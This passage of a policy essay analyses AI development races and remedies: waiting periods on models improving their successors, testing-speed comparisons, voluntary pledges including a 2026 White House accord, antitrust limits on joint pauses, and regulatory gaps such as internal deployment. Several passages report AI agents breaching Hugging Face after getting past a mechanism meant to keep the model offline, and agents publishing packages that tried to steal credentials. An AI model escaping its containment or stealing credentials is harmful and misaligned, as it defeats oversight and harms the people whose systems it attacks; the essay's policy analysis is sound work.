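A licence should not shield developers from lawsuits either, or they would have little reason to do more than it requires. Amodei says that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

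### What a common wait does to the race

The most unusual part of the November outline is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them. If the model had passed its tests, the developer could still sell it in the meantime.

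A wait costs a laboratory less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the older model. Suppose that the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the laboratory does 60 days' worth of work instead of 90. Catching up on the missing 30 takes 20 days at the faster speed, so the wait costs 20 days. If the new model makes research r times as fast, a wait of W days costs

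W × (1 − 1/r) days.

A 90-day wait therefore delays the developer by 30 days in this example. If the new model quadrupled the speed of research, the same wait would delay the developer by about 68 days. As AI does more of the research, the same rule slows developers more, without anyone having to rewrite it.

Suppose that A is 40 days ahead of B and everything else about them is equal. If A alone observes the 90-day wait, it loses 30 days with each new model, and B overtakes it at the second. If both observe it, B stays 40 days behind A, as it would without the rule, and the whole race takes longer. A's lead is also a smaller advantage, because less progress happens in 40 days. In Gan's model, described earlier, a speed limit shared by all the laboratories did as much good as a merger, while a required share of safety work did much less. A waiting period is a mild speed limit.

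The effect on the whole industry would probably be modest. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. They stress both figures are very uncertain. They also think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China.

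Anthropic has begun a short version on its own. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work may go ahead. By the formula above, if using the model would make research 1.5 times as fast, each wait sets Anthropic back just under five days relative to its rivals. Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei notes that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI, which delayed training in September, have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

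A common wait would equalise only the time after the clock starts. B could still gain ground by taking less care during training, or by splitting one large improvement into several, each too small to start the clock. If A sold its new model during the wait, B's engineers could subscribe and use it for their own research while A's staff could not. The rule would have to bind customers as well as the developer, and somebody would have to check how customers were using the model.

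### Two laboratories that test at different speeds

The choice between a fixed test, a fixed date and a fixed wait matters most when developers work at different speeds. Suppose the law requires developers A and B to complete the same tests before either may release its new model, and the two models are equally capable. B needs 30 days for the tests and A needs 90. Day 0 is the day training ends. The last column shows what happens if B finishes training 20 days after A.

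| Rule | Both finish training on day 0 | B finishes training on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only, and B skips the tests | B releases on day 0, A on day 90 | B on day 20, A on day 90 |
| Same tests | B on day 30, A on day 90 | B on day 50, A on day 90 |
| Same tests, no release before day 60 | B on day 60, A on day 90 | B on day 60, A on day 90 |
| Same tests, no release before day 90 | Both on day 90 | Both on day 90 |
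| Same tests, 60-day wait after training | B on day 60, A on day 90 | B on day 80, A on day 90 |
| Same tests, 90-day wait after training | Both on day 90 | A on day 90, B on day 110 |

With the test alone, B is the only seller for 60 days and makes $200 million in sales. Whether that is unfair depends on why B is faster. If B has built better testing tools, the sales reward it for lowering the alignment tax, and A has a good reason to build such tools too. If B has three times the staff, the rule favours larger developers. If B is rushing through tests that the law describes only loosely, the sales reward carelessness, and the standard has failed to equalise even the cost.

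A fixed release date of day 90 puts both on the market together. It also removes the 20-day lead A gained by finishing training first, which A may well resent. The greater danger is that a developer that finishes training late will not have enough time for the tests. If A had finished on day 20, it would have had 70 days for 90 days of tests, and would have had to miss the date or test less thoroughly. A fixed date without a compulsory test is even worse, because A could meet it by skipping any tests that did not fit.

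A 90-day wait that starts when each laboratory finishes training avoids this. A has enough time for its tests however late it starts, and it keeps the lead it earned in training. B gains nothing by rushing its tests, so it can spend its 60 spare days fixing the problems they reveal. But B also gains nothing from faster testing tools, and over the years a rule like this could leave everyone testing slowly. A 60-day wait is a compromise, because A is 30 days behind B instead of 60 and still has some reason to speed up.

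If the rule is a licence, the authority also needs time to review the results. Suppose each review takes 30 days. Without a wait, B gets its licence on day 60 and A on day 120. To bring them level, the wait would have to last 120 days, or the authority would have to review A's results as they came in and finish by day 90. Each extra day of delay also helps developers the law does not reach.

### Objections and replies

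A uniform set of tests burdens small developers more than large ones. SB 53 addresses this by exempting smaller developers from the framework and requiring little more from them than basic facts about each model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a bill in Congress with more tiers. An approved outside body would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate, while the next tier would need only an auditor to confirm that they followed their own frameworks.

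But SB 53's exemption would let a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers train a model as powerful as A's without writing a framework. A revenue-based exemption therefore makes sense for paperwork, but whether a developer must test for dangerous abilities should depend on the model. Governments could keep those tests affordable by running or paying for them.

Another objection is that the industry may capture the licensor. Established companies have the experts and lobbyists, and they gain the most from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Some critics think that this is already happening, and Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) makes the charge in its title. To stop developers from picking lenient testers, Anthropic's framework would rate and assign evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads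 like a Cold War playbook*. That would not stop a government from favouring one company, but Amodei would also allow releases to be blocked only because of the four dangers and add protection against political favouritism.

Regulatory capture is less of a risk with a waiting period than with a licence, because an official only has to check a date. A regulator could therefore use a common waiting period as the basic rule and block only the models that fail a test. Companies would then focus their lobbying on which models are capable enough to trigger the wait.

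Approval can also slow down people who want to use AI for defence. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that models able to find software flaws on a large scale can help secure critical systems as well as threaten them. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. Suppose developer A has a model ready, and an unregulated rival will release an equally capable one in five months. If A releases its model now, defenders have five months to use it to repair their systems before attackers can use the rival's, but if approval delays the release by 90 days, they have only two.

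The reply is to delay general release but let hospitals, banks and the makers of widely used software have the model early, under a licence that requires supervision while the tests continue. Amodei's waiting period would not prevent this, because it applies only to research on more capable AI. Such exceptions need firm limits, because work that makes a model better at finding flaws in other people's software can also make it better at writing software, and B would have a strong incentive to label its research as security work.

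## Agreements among developers without a law

Licences, compulsory tests and waiting periods require legislation. Developers can also promise each other to take the same measures, and governments have encouraged safety pledges three times since 2023. A pledge can take effect within weeks and cover developers in different countries without a treaty. But a developer that breaks one faces no fine, so it needs some other reason to comply.

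### How a mutual commitment is supposed to work

In the earlier example, two months of extra testing cost each laboratory $120 million in staff, computing and postponed sales. Suppose that every model sold without those tests costs each laboratory an expected $100 million, because an accident with either laboratory's model would bring lawsuits and harsher rules for both. The table compares each laboratory's outcome with a baseline of selling at once and having no accidents.

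| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | Each loses $120 million | A loses $220 million, B breaks even |
| A does not test | A breaks even, B loses $220 million | Each loses $200 million |

In the top right corner, where A tests and B does not, B breaks even because the $100 million in sales it takes from A offsets the expected cost of its own untested model. Both laboratories would rather test together than skip the tests together, but each does better by skipping them whatever the other does. If A promises to test regardless, it risks the worst result in the table.

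A therefore has to make a promise that binds it only while B does the same. A also has to be able to see whether B tested, and breaking the promise must cost B more than the $120 million it would gain. If A would notice only half of all breaches, the cost of being caught has to be above $240 million.

Without a law, much of that cost has to come from A's response. If A stops testing its later models too, B loses $200 million on each instead of $120 million. After two such models, B has lost an extra $160 million, which is more than the $120 million it gained. The threat works if B expects to compete with A for several more models and A finds out quickly. It fails if B thinks its next model will put it too far ahead for A to catch up. A needs no threat in the race that Choi and his colleagues attribute to fear of missing out.

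### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

When there are more than two laboratories, a developer can sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough rivals have signed, much as many treaties come into force after a set number of countries ratify them. The pledge doesn't bind anyone until then, so no careful developer has to accept its limits before rivals do.

Suppose six similar laboratories are considering a pledge to test their models, which takes effect only if enough of them sign. Testing costs each laboratory $120 million, and each untested model costs every laboratory an expected $30 million. If five sign, each avoids $150 million of expected harm, so the pledge is worth its cost. If only four sign, they break even at best. But with a threshold of five, every laboratory would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, because it would lose an expected $30 million from its own untested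 model instead of spending $120 million on testing, and would have the market to itself for two months. If all six must sign, no laboratory can gain by refusing, because its refusal would cancel the pledge and leave it with $180 million of expected losses. However, requiring all six gives the least willing developer a veto.

Counting signatures also gives a small laboratory the same weight as the market leader. A better trigger would require signatures from specific rivals, or from developers that together hold a set share of computing power.

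The conditional promises in Anthropic's current policy come close to this design. But they take effect when Anthropic itself is confident that its rivals are doing the same, so a rival that wanted to trigger them could not be sure when it had done enough. OpenAI's charter has an older conditional promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, objects that the charter has no criteria for which project would qualify or what counts as close.

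Felstead also describes coordinated pausing, a more detailed scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and withholds related research. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and adequate precautions are in place.

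Under this scheme, a developer that finds a danger does not lose ground by admitting it, so it has less reason to avoid looking. But a developer far behind the leader would lose little in a common pause and might abuse the scheme to cause one, which is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The actual pledges have been much looser. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do.

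The pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration set no minimum amount of testing, no pass mark and no penalty, so a developer could comply with a week of tests. No company's promise depended on what the others did. The administration presented the pledges as a first step and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

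At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

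That deadline may have mattered. Meta published its first framework in the same month, so it could as easily have been meeting the deadline as slowly imitating Anthropic. But every signatory chose its own thresholds, so one company could promise never to cross a threshold far more permissive than another's.

### Clauses that release a developer when a rival goes ahead

Several safety frameworks also allowed exceptions. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

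OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause that applied if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

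These clauses limit what a careful developer can lose, and they might discourage a careless one if it knew that rivals would quickly match it. But the careless developer keeps the lead it has gained, and the clauses let others become less careful too. If A needs only to be somewhat safer than B, and C only somewhat safer than A, then B in effect sets the standard for all three.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

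Anthropic's original promise to pause was stronger because it did not depend on rivals, but the company dropped it in February 2026. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This corresponds to the case in the table where A tests alone and loses $220 million.

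Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws it then has promised very little. Rivals were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and people who joined or trusted the company because of it could reasonably feel misled. Every laboratory can make Anthropic's argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

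Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals are only a few months behind. The critics are right that promises in general have lost credibility, because a rival now has less reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic could restore some of that credibility by publishing exactly which developers would have to do what for its conditional promises to take effect.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

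On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

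Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and Huang helped gather support for the draft. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

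Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which cover companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

| Layer | What each company agrees to have | What it still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
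| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and safeguards against models breaking into other systems | How much danger is too much |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and authority |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Whom to hire and how much to show them |
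| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Whether to delay a release |

The accord set no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. It also gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. An auditor can report a serious danger to the board committee, but the company decides whether to act, and acting would put it at a disadvantage. The direct line to the board is still useful, because managers would find it harder to ignore a warning that also went to the directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

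Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that such controls do not always work. For example, the OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

Trump said that top tech firms had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, which he called "morally binding". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, viewed the accord more favorably and thought it aimed to balance regulation with the freedom to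 innovate, including in safety.

### What the signatories have done since

The companies agreed on their first deadlines, listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about directors is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

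Outsiders will be able to check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the audits. Each auditor will also test a company against standards that the company chose.

Anthropic had already gone further by letting METR's evaluators work inside the company, and an embedded evaluator like this could serve as the accord's third layer. The other five companies have pledged to bring in an outside auditor, but the published deadlines do not specify whether the auditor will read a summary or have the same access as an employee. The six companies' audits could therefore differ from one another as much as METR's reviews of Anthropic have.

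Some developers have also held back on their own. Amodei has called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on the day of the accord that his company was "pacing" its progress. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. The accord does not require either company to hold back, and each can stop doing so whenever a rival gets too close.

### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

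A promise to delay would do the most to remove the disadvantage of being cautious, but it is also the promise most likely to break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, under the "rule of reason". But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", so good intentions are no defence.

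If A and B agree to hold back their models for two months, they are two competitors agreeing to restrict output. Felstead applies the law to four versions of coordinated pausing:

- If each developer decides by itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, they run a considerable risk of a per se violation.
- If each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses whenever anyone's model fails, a court may still see a joint restriction. The developers would have a better argument for the rule of reason, since an independent body would be applying objective tests. Courts have used the milder standard for college sports, where competing teams have to agree on rules before there can be a game.
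- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Other kinds of cooperation also carry antitrust risks. Two developers could not, without legal risk, agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing, and they should not tell each other their release dates. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety work, such as sharing incident reports or testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models. But the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and the uncertainty alone may deter companies. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what was allowed.

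Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under antitrust law's rule of reason but excludes agreements that restrict output. He would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also suggests that Congress exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this.

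The agencies could act sooner. In December 2024, they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. The old safe harbours would not have helped much, because one covered collaborators with no more than 20 per cent of the market, and another required at least three independent research efforts elsewhere. Developers can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan. Neither guidance nor such a reply would stop a private plaintiff from suing, and a new administration could reverse either.

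Only the amendment to the 1993 Act would clearly help with the penalty for caution, since an exemption for sharing information would not let A and B wait together. A Congress willing to permit joint pauses might also be willing to require them, which would avoid the antitrust problem. Permission is easier to ask for, though, because no company would have to do anything. The accord as it stands probably raises few antitrust problems, because companies that each hire an auditor and set their own standards are not restricting output. For the same reason, it does little about lead time.

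### Commitments as a step towards a law, and as a substitute

The pledges so far do badly on all three of the earlier tests, which concern equal costs, equal timing and reaching every serious rival.

| Commitment | Same safety work? | Same timing? | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No, companies choose their tests | No | Seven American companies at first |
| Seoul, 2024 | No, companies choose their thresholds | Only for publishing a framework | Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese |
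| White House Accord, 2026 | No, companies choose their standards | Only for setting up controls and audits | Six American companies, without Microsoft or Amazon |
| Coordinated pausing (proposed) | Yes, if evaluators use the same tests | Yes, developers stop together | Whoever signs |

A commitment can reasonably replace a law where the measure takes little effort, rivals can see whether a developer has taken it, and a developer gains little by cheating. Reporting newly discovered jailbreaks to each other is a good example, because every laboratory benefits from the warnings and the others soon notice if one never shares any. Months of extra testing do not meet these conditions, because a developer can secretly shorten them and gain a lead that outweighs any embarrassment at being caught.

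A commitment helps lead to a law when it gives legislators something to copy, as the company frameworks did. The accord may do the same, since its signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". They also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and Amodei called the document only "a start".

The administration seems to see the accord differently. Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development, and his adviser David Sacks treated the accord as if no further work was needed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. A pledge used in place of regulation can leave cautious developers at a disadvantage and delay the law that might remove it.

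The standards due on 31 January will be the first real evidence of what the accord achieves. If the six companies publish largely similar standards, a legislature could require Microsoft, Amazon and all other developers to meet them. If each company keeps its standards private, legislators will have nothing to copy, and opponents of a law can still cite the accord as a reason not to pass one.

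## When competition moves to what the rules leave out

Suppose a legislature turned the accord's standards into law, so that laboratories A and B had to run the same tests for the same length of time. B could no longer gain on A by testing less. But no law can list every precaution, and the two would still be rivals. Even if both complied with the law, B might let its staff use a new model before anyone had checked it, or move researchers from alignment to product work. This is racing above the floor, meaning competition by skimping on precautions the rules leave out.

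### Why effort goes to what someone measures

The economic argument comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the paper's model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. The worker has limited attention, so a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. Factory workers paid by the item may produce more items but of lower quality, or neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

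Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the reward for a measurable task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. In their model, a fixed wage is sometimes best because the worker will do some work without extra pay.

Suppose laboratories A and B each spend $40 million on the safety of a new model, half on tests and half on alignment research that no test measures. A law then requires each to spend $30 million on tests. If competition keeps the total at $40 million, each laboratory cuts its research spending to $10 million. The models may be safer or more dangerous than before, but the regulator sees only that spending on tests has risen by half.

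Weakening the rule on tests would not solve this. An employer can stop paying by the item, but a legislature cannot stop customers and investors from rewarding speed, so the money saved on tests might not go back into research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion, that an employer can protect a hard-to-measure task by restricting whatever competes with it, is more useful here. The common waiting period described earlier works this way, because a developer that gains less by hurrying has less reason to take people off alignment research. A joint project would also remove much of the reward for speed, though its managers might still favour the work that their governments measured.

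Before 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled American airline fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed for passengers by offering more flights. If the fare is $100 and a flight costs $6,000, airlines keep adding flights until each carries about 60 passengers and only breaks even. If the Board raises the fare to $120, they add more flights until each carries about 50, and they make no extra profit.

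GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that airlines could have charged less and still earned returns comparable to those of other companies if they had filled more of their seats and flown each aircraft more. Passengers at least got a wider choice of flights. If AI developers compete by neglecting precautions, most of the people who bear the risk get nothing in return.

### When a rule covers only one of two companies

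Effort can also shift between companies. Laufer and colleagues model a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. The regulator announces minimum safety levels before either company acts. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist then adds to both. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds.

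In the simplest version, the companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is below its current level. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops contributing. The specialist then contributes only the required 0.4, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this version, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe.

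Floors on both companies can work much better, because each can invest more when the other has to as well. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 and safety doubles. Each also earns more from its safety work after costs, 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Trust alone would not get them there. If the developer contributed 0.5 without a rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's earnings from safety after costs would fall to 0.125.

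Laufer and his colleagues proved that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs take this form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Weak floors on the specialist could still backfire in simulations where the companies could renegotiate how they shared revenue. A floor on the developer alone never backfired. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers.

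The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that neither company has a competitor, and that the specialist cannot make the AI model less safe. The researchers note that retraining can weaken an AI model's safeguards, and Laufer says their analysis does not measure the effect of any existing law. Still, the analysis is a good reason for a safety floor to cover the developer of the underlying AI model, not only the companies that build products on it.

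### When a rule delays release

A badly designed delay might move the race to an earlier stage. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considers two identical firms that each decide when to release a model. Quality improves with development time, but at a slowing rate, and a better model does less harm. The first firm to release gets a larger market share.

In Qi's main example, the first firm to release its model gets 70 per cent of the market. Both firms fear coming second, so they release at time 0.38, when their models have reached 32 per cent of the highest possible quality. The best time for society would be 2.64, when quality would be 93 per cent. A minimum standard of 93 per cent achieves the best outcome, because neither firm can get ahead by releasing an unfinished model.

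Qi then considers a mandatory delay, under which each firm must announce that its model is finished and wait before releasing it. The firm cannot improve the model during the wait, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug under review. Qi concludes that firms would race to announce. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but quality would fall to 17 per cent.

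This conclusion does not follow from the payoffs in the model. The wait postpones both firms' income by the same amount, so it gives neither a new reason to announce early. A firm that announced first at 0.19 would earn about 0.12, while one that let its rival go first and then took its time would earn about 0.21. Both would therefore still announce at 0.38 and release their models 0.19 later. The models would be as poor as they would have been without the wait.

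A waiting period is useful only if developers can fix the problems they find during it. Qi accepts that waiting could improve quality if firms were allowed to keep working. But a firm could then announce a model long before it was ready and finish it during the waiting period. Starting the wait when training ends, as described earlier, would prevent this if the regulator checked the end date against computing records and allowed only safety fixes afterward.

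Qi's minimum standard does so well partly because the model uses a single number for both quality and safety. Firms in the model have no other precautions to neglect, and further development always makes an AI system less harmful. Real developers can neglect other precautions, and a real system can become more harmful as it gets better at breaking into computers.

### Five areas that current rules barely cover

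**Models used only inside the company.** Most duties apply when a developer releases a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found gaps in the European, Californian and New York laws and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would ban developers that did not comply from releasing models, but not from using them internally. The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from the documents that developers must publish.

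According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers a company's internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because a company that connects a model to its own tools and uses it is putting an AI system into service. But developers must give the Commission a detailed report only on models they place on the market.

Staff often use versions of a model without the usual safeguards, and may give these versions access to the company's code or let them start training runs. If the law required tests before sale but not before internal use, B's staff could use a new model immediately while A's staff waited for the test results. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait set a laboratory back 20 days, and here only A would lose that time.

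The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal test at OpenAI. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but that the Act might not have required a report if only the unreleased model had been involved. A second model, which went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, made the case for reporting clearer. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

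A developer's most valuable internal use of a model may be building the next one. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. But faster AI research is not itself among the catastrophic risks in SB 53 or the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to examine. A developer could test a model for the listed dangers, find none, and then hand most of its research over to the model.

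The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, but this boundary is untested. It is also hard to draw, because a company can put a model to useful work while still improving it. Treating every experiment as deployment would slow ordinary research, including safety research.

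**Alignment research that no test measures.** The European and American laws described earlier require tests and reports, but they set no minimum for research into why models misbehave. Training a model to pass the official tests costs less than this research and looks just as good to outsiders, who can rarely tell how much computing power or staff time a developer gives to the research. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that year. The case shows how easily a developer can cut research that nobody outside the company checks, but it predates these laws, so it is not evidence that testing rules cause developers to neglect research.

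**Updates after release.** Developers keep changing their models after assessing them. Under California's and New York's laws, the company decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code gives more guidance, listing extra tools and more computing per answer as reasons to update a report, but the developer still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when a single update raises its score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than 5 per cent. Ten updates of 4 per cent each would raise the score by 48 per cent without a new assessment. Kwon and Casper worry most about models used inside the company, because no customers need a stable version of them.

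**Models built from another model's outputs.** Training a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, can give it much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several small models distilled from its R1 model. If the larger model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one 3 × 10^25, the small one would probably fall below California's threshold of 10^26. LawAI points out that public data is not enough to tell whether the main model in the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold. If it was below, SB 53's duty to report incidents would not have applied to it, however much damage it did.

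### How a regulator could notice

| Area | Possible sign of a shift | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff start using new models long before the required tests finish | Logs of the computing that unreleased models use |
| Automated research | Each human reviewer approves more AI-written code every month | Records of code reviews |
| Alignment research | Scores on the required tests rise while results on secret audits stay flat | Audit results, staff lists and computing budgets |
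| Updates | Many updates fall just below the size that triggers an assessment | Version history, and the total change since the last full assessment |
| Models built from outputs | Models just below the compute threshold perform like those above it | Benchmark results and records of training data |

None of these signs is proof, since a reviewer who approves more code each month may have better tools. Comparing developers is more informative, especially before and after a rule takes effect. If A and B both used to finish testing new models before using them, and B's staff now start using them two months earlier, the regulator should ask B why.

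A regulator also needs the right to see the records. Large developers send California summaries of their internal risks, but these cover only the assessments they choose to carry out. As LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to notice a shift, because they can see what staff are working on and which models they use.

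### Three remedies and their costs

A general duty of care would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, in addition to any specific measures in the law. B could not defend giving an untested model control of its research by saying that no rule forbade it. But the duty would be less precise than a specific rule, so A might read it strictly and B loosely, and B would keep its advantage until a court ruled against it, perhaps only after an accident. Courts may also judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, so if every developer skipped the same precaution, the legal standard could fall too. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of what it considers reasonable and updating them often.

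Another option is to extend the specific rules. LawAI recommends that California apply its reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including internal models, models still in training, and models below the compute threshold. Developers would have to report any case of a model getting around their controls, even if it did no harm. They would also report every three months on the risks from automated AI research, and a state agency could add new kinds of incident without waiting for a new law. To keep developers from choosing not to look for incidents, LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting them.

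These changes would cover much of what the current rules leave out, and they rely on events that an official can recognise. They would also mean more paperwork, more disputes over what counts as research, and more secrets for the state to protect. Reporting an incident does not prevent it, so a law would still need to require tests before staff could use a powerful model. Developers could also still compete on whatever the list left out, however long it became.

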